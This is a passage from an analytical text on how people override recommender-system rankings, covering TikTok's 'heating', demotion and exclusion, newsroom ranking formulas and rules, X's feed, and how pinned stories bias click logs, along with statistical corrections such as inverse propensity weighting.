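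TikTok staff entered the number of views they wanted for a video, and the system made sure the video reached it, according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*. It is unclear how the system did this. It could have paced the video's distribution or kept inserting the video into feeds until it had enough views. Either way, staff set the result that the ranking is supposed to produce, rather than only the video's place in the ranking.

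Employees of both TikTok and ByteDance could heat videos, and Forbes found that they had a good deal of freedom in choosing them. Gizmodo reported that a document titled "TikTok Heating Policy" listed approved reasons, including attracting influencers, promoting diverse content, pushing important information and promoting relevant videos that the algorithm had missed. The last reason is close to an editor's reason for overriding a model. But according to Forbes, TikTok used heating mainly for commercial purposes, boosting videos by influencers and brands it wanted as partners in the hope that high view counts would persuade them to make deals.

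Forbes inferred that heating may have benefited those creators to the detriment of others. Some loss to others seems unavoidable, since a user who watches a heated video has less time for the rest of the feed. Forbes could not establish which creators lost views, or whether viewers liked the heated videos less than those they would otherwise have seen.

According to internal documents and three unnamed sources, employees in several cases heated their own accounts or those of spouses and other personal contacts. This broke company policy, and in one case it brought an account more than 3 million views. Viewers could not tell, because TikTok did not label heated videos. In December 2022 the company announced panels explaining why each video appeared in a user's feed, but the announcement did not mention heating.

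TikTok told Gizmodo that it promotes some videos to diversify what people see and to introduce celebrities and emerging creators, and that only a few people, based in the US, could approve videos for promotion there. It said promoted videos make up about 0.002 per cent of videos in For You feeds, while an internal document gives their share of daily views as 1 to 2 per cent. Both figures can be true because one is a share of videos and the other a share of views. According to Good Morning America, TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, told Congress on 23 March 2023 that local teams in various countries approve heating.

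The fullest official description of heating is in TikTok's *Responses to Additional Questions for the Record* (2023), which the company sent to a House committee that May. A content operations team approved or rejected heating requests from a limited number of employees in other departments. The team judged whether the video was engaging, meaningful and timely, and whether heating it served content diversity, quality and business objectives. The company's example was a video by an artist about to perform a concert on TikTok's live service. TikTok said it did not heat videos in the US at any government's request, and answered "No" when asked whether it had heated content related to members of Congress, Biden administration staff, governors or political activists.

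These answers conflict with Forbes's sources on whether approval guaranteed more views. TikTok wrote that it did not, because the recommendation system would not heat low-quality content such as reposted or irrelevant videos. Both accounts could be true if the system pursued the target only for videos that passed a quality check. They could also describe different periods, since TikTok answered more than three months after the report and said it was still refining the audit of heating requests. No outside audit has resolved the conflict, but the internal documents are better evidence of what staff could do before January 2023, while the written answers mainly show what procedure the company was prepared to defend afterwards.

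In July 2024 the US Justice Department cited heating in its defence of the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. In its filing, the department called the threat that TikTok or ByteDance could manipulate the algorithm "not an abstract one" (The Washington Times, 2024). The department relied on public reporting about heating, so its filing does not independently confirm what Forbes found.

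TikTok's US business changed hands in January 2026, when ByteDance completed a deal for a joint venture with non-Chinese investors. According to Fortune (2026), the venture will set content moderation policies for US users and retrain the recommendation algorithm on US data. An announcement carried by the investment firm Silver Lake also gives the venture decision-making authority over moderation. These powers don't establish who may heat a video, because heating works outside the scores that retraining changes, and moderation usually concerns restricting posts instead of promoting them. In 2023 TikTok said that only vetted staff of its US Data Security unit would be able to heat US videos, under an agreement it was then negotiating with the government. Fortune describes the new arrangement as very similar to a plan ByteDance proposed years ago, but it is unclear whether the arrangement includes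 that restriction or whether heating continues at all.

TikTok has also offered boosts to videos that meet a published condition. Tubefilter's *TikTok sets up shop* describes screenshots in which the company invited some creators to post landscape videos longer than a minute, promising "boosted views within 72 hours". Creators would not be paid for those views. These creators knew about the boost and how to qualify for it, whereas heating depended on a private decision about each video.

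### Demotion and exclusion

Demotion works like a boost but lowers the score. Multiplying A's score by 0.75, the factor X applies to posts from accounts a user does not follow, lowers it from 0.10 to 0.075 and puts B first. Expected clicks drop by about 4 per cent, as in the earlier swap of A and B. A reader with a click probability of 0.12 for A still sees it first, because the demoted score of 0.09 is higher than B's 0.08. Excluding A removes it even for this reader. B, C, D, E and P then fill the five slots, and expected clicks for a typical reader fall to 0.154, a loss of 21 per cent.

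The effect of a demotion depends on the other items in the pool. If the pool contains only five items for five slots, an item with a very low factor moves to the bottom but stays in the feed. A factor applied to every item from one source does not change the order of those items relative to one another, so it has no effect in a pool that contains only that source. An operator who wants to guarantee that nobody sees an item in a feed has to exclude it.

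According to TikTok's written answers to Congress, dozens of AI models check each newly posted video for sexual, violent or political content. If they detect a risk, TikTok does not recommend the video until a person has reviewed it. If they detect none, the video can spread at first, but a person must review it once it reaches a certain number of views and so might become a trend. Reviewers apply stricter rules as the audience grows, including rules about local culture and norms.

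TikTok removes a video from its recommendation system if reviewers find it unsuitable for a broad audience, even if the video is allowed to stay on the platform. The company gives adults using tobacco as an example. It can also exclude a video from recommendations for only one group of users. In the first two months of 2023, it made more than 65,000 videos about cosmetic surgery ineligible for teenagers' feeds.

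The procedure concentrates human review on the videos that the model promotes most, because popular videos need approval to keep spreading. An obscure video may never be reviewed. Videos that the AI models flag are excluded unless a person lifts the exclusion, whereas in the usual kind of demotion a person has to impose the restriction. Many more people could hold a video back than could promote one. TikTok said that more than 5,000 people worked on content moderation for the United States, compared with the "few people" who could approve heating there.

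TikTok allows videos on some subjects, such as recovery from self-harm, but limits how often they are eligible for recommendation. This is the reverse of an exposure minimum. Each video may be harmless or even helpful, but TikTok is concerned about the effect of one person seeing many of them.

Platforms can also use these tools for much worse reasons. Congress asked TikTok about internal guidelines, obtained by the news site The Intercept, that required moderators to suppress posts by users they considered too ugly, poor or disabled. TikTok did not dispute that the guidelines existed, but called them a misguided attempt to reduce cyberbullying. It said that it had drafted them for a limited number of countries and that they were out of use long before the article appeared. Users whose posts were suppressed under these guidelines would have had little chance of finding out, because low view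 counts could also have meant that few people wanted to watch their videos.

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, has made such decisions easier to detect. TikTok (2024) told the US Senate that it notifies users in Europe when it excludes a video from recommendation, for example because the video contains unverified claims about an ongoing election. It also tells them whether automated technology took the action and how to appeal.

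## Indirect control through pools, importance scores and rules

Boosts, demotions and exclusions apply to items that someone has singled out. People can also influence a ranking without deciding where any particular item goes, by choosing the candidate pool, rating each item's importance, setting the weights in the ranking formula, or writing rules that apply to every list.

Only some of these decisions are overrides. Setting the weights and deciding what a list is for, such as limiting a module to feature articles, are design decisions. Standing rules and importance ratings with hand-set weights are overrides. An editor also overrides the model by leaving a single eligible article out of the pool if the model would have shown it.

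### Aftenposten's pool and formula

Aftenposten uses all of these methods. Software selects most of the articles outside the editors' reserved slots, up to 90 per cent. Holzleitner and colleagues report that the software can choose only from a pool that editors compile by hand. Internal rules require the pool to include a minimum number of certain types of article, such as opinion pieces, and limit how long articles from some sections can stay in it.

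The pool is much more effective for keeping articles out of the automated part of the page than for getting them read. An article must be in the pool to appear there, but it may still rank too low for anyone to scroll that far. Requiring a minimum number of opinion pieces in the pool therefore guarantees only that the software will consider them.

The software gives each article in the pool three scores from 0 to 100. Popularity depends on how many clicks the article received in a recent period, and performance on its click-through rate on the front page. Recency combines the time of publication with the news value that journalists give the article. The ranking score is a weighted average:

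score = 0.50 × popularity + 0.25 × recency + 0.25 × performance

In 2023 Aftenposten began experimenting with a fourth score for its subscribers. It estimates how relevant an article is to one reader, using the clicks of other subscribers with similar habits, and also runs from 0 to 100. The formula becomes:

personalised score = 0.40 × popularity + 0.20 × recency + 0.20 × performance + 0.20 × personal relevance

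Suppose the pool contains a report on a celebrity trial and another on a rail strike, and the reader commutes by train.

| | Trial | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 90 | 60 |
| Recency | 40 | 80 |
| Performance | 70 | 60 |
| Personal relevance | 10 | 90 |
| Score without personalisation | 72.5 | 65 |
| Score with personalisation | 60 | 70 |

Without personalisation, every reader sees the trial above the strike. Personalisation reverses that order for the commuter. For a reader with the opposite interests, it would widen the trial's lead, with scores of 76 for the trial and 54 for the strike.

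The three older weights shrink by a fifth, so the personalised score equals 0.8 times the old score plus 0.2 times personal relevance. Personal relevance can add at most 20 points, and a 25-point lead on the old score becomes a 20-point lead before personal relevance is added. An article that leads by more than 25 points on the old score therefore stays ahead for every reader.

The journalist's rating has limited effect too. Suppose a reporter gives the strike the highest news value and this raises its recency score from 80 to 100. Without personalisation, its total rises only from 65 to 70, still behind the trial. Personalisation weakens the rating further by cutting the weight of recency from 0.25 to 0.20. The other scores, which all depend on readers' clicks, then carry 80 per cent of the weight instead of 75. The recency score also falls as an article ages, however important the journalist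 thought it was.

A data analyst, a product manager, a deputy manager from the news desk and the team behind Curate, the recommendation system of Aftenposten's owner Schibsted, chose the weights by judgement and regularly reviewed the results with the newsroom. They started cautiously, limiting personal relevance to a fifth of the score, because a larger share might lead readers to miss very recent or trending news outside their usual interests. Holzleitner and colleagues also recommend regular monitoring to stop journalists from gaming the system for short-term gains. Reporters could do so by inflating their ratings, and if every story got the top rating, the ratings would no longer distinguish between stories.

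### What personalisation changed

Aftenposten compared the two formulas for 34 days in the winter of 2023–24. It randomly assigned about 58,000 subscribers who read the paper on their phones to two groups of equal size.

| Measure | Without personalisation | With personalisation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 52.4% | 60.1% | +14.6% |
| Impressions per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 | −11.7% |
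| Clicks per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 | +1.2% |
| Active time per click | 103.4 seconds | 105.1 seconds | +1.7% |
| Different articles shown per day | 142 | 245 | +73% |
| Share of clicks on popular articles | 87.6% | 84.0% | −4.1% |

Click-through rate rose considerably, mostly because readers scrolled past fewer articles. They clicked on only about 1 per cent more. Holzleitner and colleagues infer that readers found what they wanted sooner, which is plausible because clicks did not fall and the share of clicks that readers abandoned almost at once stayed at 1.5 per cent. The gain was largest among the most active readers, whose daily click-through rate rose by 21 per cent, compared with 10 per cent among the least active.

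For individual readers, the differences were tiny. Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when neither group tends to have higher values, was below 0.02 in size for both impressions and clicks per reader. The association between a reader's group and clicking was also weak, with a Cramér's V below 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reported effect on daily click-through rates was much larger, with a Cohen's d above 2, meaning the two groups' daily averages were more than two standard deviations apart. But averages over thousands of readers vary little from day to day, so even a modest change looks large by this measure.

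Readers with personalisation also spread their attention more widely across the newspaper's sections. The Gini index, which is 0 when every section gets the same share and close to 1 when one section gets nearly everything, fell from 0.650 to 0.615 for impressions and from 0.552 to 0.542 for clicks. The study also reports that the average popularity of recommended articles, measured daily, fell by 49 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the study calculates popularity as impressions divided by the number of different articles shown, and showing many more articles to readers who scroll less automatically lowers that figure.

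The table also shows only twenty-two impressions per subscriber, which is very few for a month of scrolling through a front page, so the data probably leave out much of what people saw. This should affect the comparison between the groups less, because Aftenposten recorded both in the same way.

Aftenposten put the personalised formula into production after the test. Both groups had the same editors, pool rules and news values, so the result shows other newspapers what a little personalisation can add to a feed that editors control. Measuring what the editors' control adds would have required a test that varied that control instead.

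### Freshness at a Dutch newspaper

An earlier experiment did vary an editorial value. In *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020) studied the recommender at Het Financieele Dagblad, a Dutch financial newspaper. They first spent a month comparing the five articles that editors highlighted on the front page with the model's top five for each of 115 readers. The editors' lists covered 30 per cent of each day's articles. A single reader's recommendations covered 12 per cent, but all the readers' recommendations together covered 77 per cent. The model's recommendations came from a wider range of sections than the editors' choices, but repeated the same authors more often.

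Developers, data scientists and journalists at the newspaper then agreed that the recommender should offer fresh news and be able to surprise readers, two values that were important and feasible to build in. The team tested only freshness, which carried less risk of showing people poor recommendations. It also studied diversity, but calculating it during a visit would have required information about all the candidates at once and slowed down the page.

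The test gave the model's score and freshness equal weight:

new score = 0.5 × model's score + 0.5 × freshness

The model's own ranking is still complete without the second term, so the freshness term is a standing rule and counts as an override.

From 25 November to 4 December 2019, 1,108 volunteer readers saw either the original ranking or the one with freshness added. The freshness rule made the lists change more between updates, raising the team's measure of this from 0.946 to 0.980. It also made the recommendations slightly more surprising and diverse. Lu and colleagues measured accuracy by how close the clicked articles were to the top of each list, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure fell from 0.547 to 0.534 in one part of the site and from 0.498 to 0.474 in another, and rose from 0.537 to 0.557 in a third. None of these changes was statistically significant, and the team concluded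 that it had added an editorial value without loss of accuracy. That conclusion is generous, because a ten-day test could easily have missed a small loss.

The rule also had an unusual formula:

freshness = 1 − 1 / (1 + log(1 + h))

Here h is the number of hours between the start of the test and the article's publication. With natural logarithms, an article published 24 hours into the test gets 0.76, and one published a day later gets 0.80. Articles published eight and nine days in differ by only 0.003. If the team applied the formula as printed, the rule had much less influence at the end of the test than near the beginning. A rule that kept its full strength might have changed the lists more, and perhaps reduced accuracy more.

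### How newsrooms write, repeat and dispute rules

Most standing rules are simpler than this. Kareem and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers and product staff, and 12 of them brought up business rules. One organisation bought its recommender from a supplier but re-ranks and filters the output with rules its staff wrote with editors.

Some rules are easy to agree on. One organisation gives weather stories an expiry date so that readers don't see old forecasts. Other rules look like technical settings but have editorial effects. An engineer explained that a "most read" list usually counts clicks over the last 24 hours, so at four in the afternoon the top article may be one that was popular the day before. Choosing a shorter period gives newer stories a better chance without anyone having to pick them individually.

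Large organisations may have several versions of the same rule. One interviewee's employer does not use someone's liking for one political programme as a reason to recommend another, because it does not want to promote a political persuasion. Different teams had written this rule differently for different recommenders. If one version removed everything with a politics tag and another removed everything from the politics department, a satirical show with the tag, made by the comedy department, would be removed by the first but not the second. The interviewee did not think either version was wrong. But an editor who wants to change the policy has to find every version, or the organisation will follow two policies at once.

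Disputes often begin with an unexpected result. At one organisation, a recommender that matched articles by their content linked a report on arson attacks at a synagogue in New York to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, presumably because the texts had a good deal in common. Editors warned that the link might be inappropriate, and the data scientist who described the case agreed that not everything about Jewish people should lead to the Holocaust. This is hard to turn into a rule, because a ban on linking articles about Jewish people to articles about the Holocaust would also block a link from an article on the history of antisemitism, where it might be useful.

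The New York Times has had to change a rule that removed a story from a module once a reader had seen it several times without clicking. Under the old rule, the module could change so often for frequent visitors that it felt like a slot machine, while occasional visitors might see the same stories on visits far apart. According to Nieman Lab, the Times now counts several impressions within a set interval as one, and also removes a story once a maximum time has passed since the reader first saw it. Editors set both times using their own judgement and A/B tests. These settings affect nearly everyone who visits the page regularly, although editors never choose which story a particular reader stops seeing.

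Kareem and colleagues interviewed technical staff, so their findings cover one side of these disputes. Several interviewees found it hard to communicate with editorial teams, and one said that waiting for editors to review changes could slow the work down. Editors might well say that this review is their only chance to stop a bad rule.

### Tools for inspecting and editing a model

Editors can write better rules if they can see what the model does. Staff at three of the nine organisations described internal dashboards for this purpose. At one, editors can look up an article that did worse than expected and see, for example, that it did not attract young readers. Tools at another show recommendations side by side, which helps editors spot inappropriate pairings like the synagogue link. The Times sends its editors automatic alerts when new stories enter a pool or a headline changes.

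Kareem and colleagues also cite work with sparse autoencoders at the British newspaper The Telegraph. These neural networks split a model's numerical description of an article into separate features, which people may be able to recognise and name.

These tools help editors understand a model, but someone else usually has to change it. In *Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks*, Innerebner, Bartl and colleagues (2026) propose a recommender that editors could adjust themselves. Like other models, it learns from clicks, but it combines facts about articles and readers using the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. In this system, AND multiplies two values, and OR adds them and subtracts their product, so values of 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.4 with AND and 0.9 with OR.

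After training, the software drops the weaker connections and writes out the others as a rule. A higher threshold for dropping connections produces a shorter rule. In one version of the model, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 cut the average number of logical operations from 175 to 27. The most heavily weighted rule learned from readers of the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet was that an article must be less than a day old unless it belongs to a section called "side9". An editor who disagreed could add an exception for long features. Unlike the learned rule, this exception would be an override, because it would come from the editor and not from readers' clicks.

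On the Danish data, the system had a 69 per cent chance of ranking an article a reader clicked above one the reader did not, compared with 55 per cent for an established neural recommender. On data from Microsoft News, which contained fewer facts about articles and readers, the system scored 58 per cent and the neural recommender scored 65 per cent. Other researchers have built more accurate models for the Danish data, according to the study.

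Many of the learned rules would not help an editor much. Of the six that Innerebner and colleagues print, three are true of every article. Two others require that an article not be between 30 minutes and an hour old, which looks more like an accident of the data than a sound principle. The written rules are also simplified and can only accept or reject an article, whereas the full model can rank the accepted articles. Innerebner and colleagues tested the system on past clicks, without editors, so it is not yet known whether editors would find the rules clear enough to change with confidence. They leave combining the learned rules with editorial guidelines to future work.

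### X's "purely AI" feed

News organisations tend to present their rules as a strength, but X has presented its feed as almost free of rules. On 10 January 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish its recommendation code within seven days and update it monthly. X released the code on 20 January, according to PPC Land. Musk agreed with critics of the published code that the algorithm "sucks". He also said that it had been "purely AI" since November, Social Media Today reported.

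The description X published with the January code made the same narrower claim as the May version, that hand-engineered features and "most heuristics" were gone. It lists score adjustments for repeated authors and for accounts the user does not follow, as well as a rule that drops posts above a certain age. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* adds that the component supplying posts from followed accounts holds only the last 48 hours of them, so a three-day-old post from a followed account cannot enter the pool that way, even if the user would like it.

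The claim about features could still be true. A feature is an input to the model, and X's model learns what is relevant from a user's past behaviour without staff having to specify it. The rules work outside the model, on the pool or on the finished scores, and so do the hand-tuned weights that combine the model's predictions into a single score. The engineering newsletter Machine Learning At Scale had assumed these weights were gone, but found them in the May version of the code, covering 22 actions.

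The model's design makes at least one of the rules necessary. The model scores each post without any information about the other candidates, so the software can store a post's score and reuse it alongside different candidates. But without that information, the model cannot prevent five posts in a row by one author. X's rule about repeated authors deals with this in a further step. The Dutch newspaper faced a similar problem when it considered calculating diversity during a visit.

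In July 2026 X changed its ranking to show users' posts more often to their mutual followers, the people they follow who also follow them. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, called this "a small tweak". He said the algorithm had been missing data on mutual followers, so friends appeared less often in people's replies and the reply section felt like a battleground with strangers, Social Media Today reported.

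But some of the data was available, since X's (2026) description of its May release lists mutual-follow scores among the information the software fetches about each post. Bier may have meant that the ranking did not use them. One blogger found extra weight for replies between mutual followers in the August code. If that was the July change, it changed the objective and was not an override, even though Bier described it as boosting visibility. In either case, X's staff manually corrected a result they did not like, eight months after the feed had supposedly become purely AI.

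Outsiders could not have worked out all of this from the code. The January and May descriptions list the ranking steps but not the values of the weights. *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questions whether publishing part of the code makes the ranking clear, partly because the role of X's Grok model in prioritising posts is uncertain.

### Unforeseen events

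A newsroom that has chosen the pool, rated the articles and approved the rules often has no further need to override the result for routine decisions. An expiry date for weather stories saves an editor from removing them one by one. At the Dutch newspaper, a single term in the formula made the lists fresher with no clear loss of accuracy. Built-in rules also apply overnight, when few editors are watching the page.

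Important breaking news is much harder to handle this way. Suppose Aftenposten has just published a story of national importance that nobody has clicked on yet. If the software gives it zero for popularity and performance, even the highest recency score brings it to only 25 out of 100. The personalised formula can raise it to 40 at most, and only for a reader with the maximum personal score, which the model has little basis for predicting before anyone has read the story. The celebrity trial, with 72.5 points in the original formula, stays far above it. People have to see the new story before their clicks can raise its score.

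Aftenposten could give recency more weight. Without personalisation, and with popularity still counting twice as much as performance, recency would need more than 58 per cent of the total weight to put the new story above the trial. That weight would also apply on quiet days, pushing popular articles below almost anything that journalists had just published and rated highly. The newspaper could instead write a rule that puts any article with the top news value in first place. But a journalist who gives that rating would be deciding where the story goes, just as if they had pinned it.

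Other events reveal problems that nobody had thought to write a rule for. After the synagogue attacks, editors could perhaps have written a rule to prevent similar links, but someone had to notice the first link and judge it inappropriate. The test at Aftenposten did not show how its formula handles such events, because no major news event occurred during those 34 days. Holzleitner and colleagues note that an earthquake or the outbreak of a war can immediately change what people read, so the editors' right to override the rules still matters.

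Building editorial judgement into the ranking therefore seems likely to reduce routine overrides without removing the need for exceptional ones. The Times combines both approaches during major news events. When editors decide that an event is important enough to need follow-up articles, they can set up algorithmic modules to show this additional coverage alongside the main group of stories. The algorithm can then sort the articles by likely interest.

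## What the model learns from overridden results

An override can affect a feed long after an editor has removed it. While a story is pinned to the top of the page, more people see it than would have under the model's ranking, and some of them click. The software logs those clicks, and engineers train the next model on the logs. That model ranks the story, and others like it, partly on clicks that resulted from the editor's decision.

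Recommenders have this kind of feedback loop even without overrides. Readers can click only on what a feed shows them, so retraining on their clicks amplifies the gaps in the data, as the review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulates an online shop whose recommenders retrain periodically on customers' purchases. Individual customers bought a wider range of products, but total sales became more concentrated on a few items with most of the recommenders. If clicks on a feed behave similarly, an override gives one item a head start in a process that already favours popular items.

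### The logs after a pin

Suppose an editor pins P to slot 1 of the example feed for every reader, and the software logs an impression for each of the five items whenever the page loads.

| Slot | Item | Examination probability | Click-through rate in the logs | Rate divided by examination probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 1.0 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 2 | A | 0.6 | 6.0% | 10% |
| 3 | B | 0.4 | 3.2% | 8% |
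| 4 | C | 0.3 | 1.8% | 6% |
| 5 | D | 0.2 | 1.0% | 5% |

People who look at C are twice as likely to click as people who look at P, but P has the higher click-through rate because everyone looks at slot 1. A model trained on the logged rates would put P third when the pin ends, above C and D. Dividing each rate by the examination probability restores the right order. This correction can't update the estimate for E, which dropped out of the feed and has no new data.

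This particular mistake corrects itself. In slot 3, P's rate falls to 1.2 per cent, below C's 1.8 per cent, so the next model moves P down again. If each model uses every item's most recent rate, and E keeps the 0.8 per cent it earned before the pin, P drops out and E returns in the fourth model after the pin.

A stronger pinned story can stay at the top indefinitely. Suppose the editor pins B above A. The logs then show a click rate of 8.0 per cent for B in slot 1 and 6.0 per cent for A in slot 2, although readers who look at A are more likely to click than those who look at B. A model trained on these rates keeps B first after the editor releases the pin. The next logs contain the same rates, and the feed keeps losing 4 per cent of its clicks. Any item with a click probability above 0.06 would stay above A in this way, because A's click rate in slot 2 is only 6.0 per cent. The error therefore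 lasts longest when the pinned story is nearly as good as the one it displaced, which also makes the error hard to notice.

### Demand the model had missed

Clicks on a pinned story can also give the model accurate information about which readers are interested in it. Suppose again that only a quarter of readers are interested in P, and that the model has no record of this. While the pin lasts, everyone sees P and all its clicks come from that quarter. A personalised model can then put P first only for those readers, which raises expected clicks from 0.195 to 0.206 per visit.

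The pin reduced clicks per visit to 0.150, so each visit during the pin loses as many clicks as four later visits gain. Most news stories are out of date before later visits could make up for that loss. The pin is more likely to produce a net gain in clicks if the model also learns that these readers like P's subject, because it can apply that to other stories.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment in which a brief boost had lasting effects. One of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record videos telling viewers to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a fixed amount to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10 per cent of users. The boost stopped for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000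 users from this group with 100,000 from the rest.

About 18 per cent of the boosted group received a reminder to go to bed, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But the boosted group used the app 14.75 per cent more at night during the campaign, and 2.2 per cent more overall. Their total use stayed up to 1 per cent higher for six weeks after the boost ended, and their night-time use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week.

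Luo and colleagues attribute this to what they call forced exploration. They argue that the model had seldom shown some users celebrity content they would have liked, so it had too little evidence to change its ranking until the boost provided it. Afterwards, users' feeds contained a larger share of games, anime and sports and a smaller share of books, cars and current affairs. The categories that gained most tended to be ones that celebrity fans had been seeing before the experiment.

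The increase was spread across almost all categories, which fits a change in the ranking better than the idea that the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrities. Advertisements should have made users more likely to watch celebrity-related videos in particular when the feed offered them. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change.

Because the platform assigned users at random, the boost very probably caused the lasting increase, but the explanation is less certain because Luo and colleagues observed feeds and not the model. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6 per cent over the eight weeks after the campaign, compared with 3.9 per cent for games, which is odd if the model had mainly learned that users were interested in celebrities. The ranking also uses the time of day, so people who stayed up later may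 have received more games for that reason alone. The estimated effect is also surprisingly large for one short video, with night-time use nearly doubling among people who saw a reminder because of the boost.

If the explanation is right, the model learned something accurate about users, and the feed became more engaging. That was a failure for a campaign meant to get people off the app at night. An operator therefore cannot assume that what a model learns from an override will serve the override's purpose.

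### Weighting clicks by the chance of a look

Dividing by examination probability is a simple case of inverse propensity weighting. The propensity here is the probability that a reader looks at the slot where an item appeared. The method gives more weight to clicks in slots that few people look at:

estimated click probability = (1 / n) × Σ click / e(slot)

The sum covers all n impressions of an item. "Click" is 1 if the reader clicked and 0 otherwise, and e(slot) is the examination probability. In slot 4, each click counts as 1/0.3, or 3.33 clicks. A thousand impressions of C there produce 18 clicks on average, which count as 60, giving the correct 6 per cent.

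*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the estimate is right on average because the chance of a click is the examination probability times the item's appeal, and the weight cancels the examination probability. Statisticians had used such weights to study cause and effect without experiments, and *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) applied them to position effects in rankings.

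The correction makes estimates noisier. After 1,000 impressions in slot 4, the estimate for C has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.75 if C had been in slot 1. The correction also treats all readers as average, an assumption that *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) criticises. If the 30 per cent of readers who scroll as far as slot 4 like C more than the others do, and click on it 10 per cent of the time, C's click rate in the logs is 3 per cent. The correction raises this to 10 per cent, level with A, although the average for all readers is still 6 per cent.

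### A story pinned for everyone

A click log doesn't contain the examination probabilities the formula needs, so engineers have to estimate them by comparing clicks on the same item in different slots. If readers click A 10 per cent of the time in slot 1 and 6 per cent in slot 2, they look at slot 2 about 0.6 times as often as slot 1. The 2016 method got these comparisons by moving randomly chosen search results to the top.

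When editors fill slot 1 for everyone with stories that appear nowhere else, no comparison is possible. P's 3.0 per cent click rate could equally mean that everyone looks at slot 1 and 3 per cent of them click, that 60 per cent look and 5 per cent of those click, or that half look and 6 per cent of those click. P is weaker than every other item in the first case and as good as C in the last. More data does not help, because every additional visit also shows P in slot 1.

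Engineers can narrow the range by assuming, reasonably, that people look at slot 1 at least as often as slot 2. If slot 2's examination probability is known to be 0.6, P's click probability must lie between 0.03 and 0.05. E's is 0.04, so it is still unclear which of the two deserves the last place in the feed.

*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the general condition under which a model can use clicks to separate the appeal of items from the effect of position. Each slot is a point in a graph, and two points are connected if the same item has appeared in both slots. Every point must connect to every other, directly or through other points. Even then, the estimates are correct only up to a common factor, but this is enough to sort items. If a top slot is reserved for stories that never appear further down, its point is isolated, so the model cannot separate the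 appeal of those stories from the effect of the slot.

E has a different problem because it did not appear at all. *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings* (2020) proposes weighting each click by one divided by the item's chance of being seen across all the lists the software might show. This corrects for an item's absence from some lists, but not from all of them. As long as P's pin applies to everyone, E's chance of being seen is zero, so calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero.

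### Remedies and their costs

Recording which impressions result from an override is the easiest remedy, and most of the others depend on it. VG's data, for example, included whether an editor or the algorithm had placed each article, so Klimashevskaia and colleagues could compare the two. They noted that the editors' choices might have received extra clicks because of their better positions, but thought the effect could be negligible for paywalled articles below the top rows.

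Tagging only P, the pinned item, would be incomplete, because the pin also moved A, B, C and D. The software should record the slot the model would have given each item. Standing rules are harder to tag. A maximum age for articles, for example, keeps older ones from being shown, and the log has no entry for an article that nobody saw.

Engineers can use the tags to exclude P's impressions from training. This prevents clicks caused by P's position from being counted as appeal, but it also removes the data on who was interested in P. In the example feed, slot 1 receives 40 per cent of all looks, so this discards a lot of data. Exclusion also doesn't correct for the pin's effect on other stories. Story A has a click rate of 6.0 per cent below the pin, while a weaker story with a click probability of 0.08 has a rate of 8.0 per cent at the top of an ordinary page. Engineers need to check their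 test data too, because a model that has learned to favour pinned stories may do well on a test that contains the same bias.

Another option is to keep the clicks and have the model estimate the effect of position. Many companies use a "two-tower" model for this. One part estimates an item's appeal from facts about it, and the other estimates the effect of its slot. Engineers train them together to predict clicks, then use only the first part to rank. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that this can work even if no item changes slot, provided that similar items appear in different slots. For example, the model could compare a report on a rail strike with a similar report further down the page. But the most important story of the day may have no such counterpart, and the more facts the model uses, the fewer stories will count as similar.

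Editors' reasons for placing a story can also cause errors in this kind of model. Hager and colleagues simulated a million search sessions using data from Microsoft's Bing. In one test, the original ranking used 136 facts about each query and document, but the new model could use only 100 of them. An editor who pins stories for reasons missing from the model's data creates a similar problem. The model's estimates of the effect of position were wrong, and the errors grew as the original ranking became less varied. Weighting each observation by the inverse of how often that item appeared in that slot reduced the additional error, but it did nothing when the ranking never varied. Hager and colleagues recommend these weights mainly when engineers cannot correct the model itself, for example because nobody documented the business rules behind past rankings.

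Withholding the override from a small random share of visits solves the problem more directly. Suppose 5 per cent of visits show the model's own list, A to E, while the rest show P, A, B, C and D. A then appears in slots 1 and 2, B in 2 and 3, C in 3 and 4, and D in 4 and 5. These shared items allow all five slots to be compared, so the correction also works for P, although P never leaves slot 1. E also gets some impressions again.

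But such a group produces data slowly. Out of 10,000 visits, 500 omit the pin, and E gets four clicks in them on average. One click more or less changes its estimated click probability by a percentage point. The examination probabilities are easier to estimate because they belong to the slots, so a publisher can combine data from many pins. Estimating them also takes fewer impressions with popular stories than with unpopular ones. By Chen and colleagues' formula, comparing slots 1 and 2 takes less than a third as many impressions with A as with P.

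With a holdout group, some readers also miss a story that the editors wanted everyone to see. Leaving out one reader in twenty may be acceptable for a feature article, but probably not for a story about a change to the voting rules. The publisher could instead show the story to the holdout group in slot 2, but 40 per cent of that group would not look at it, and E would still be missing from every list.

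The group is not entirely free of the override's effects either, because the model that ranks its stories has usually trained on clicks from everyone else. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this problem would make the boost's measured effect too small in their experiment.

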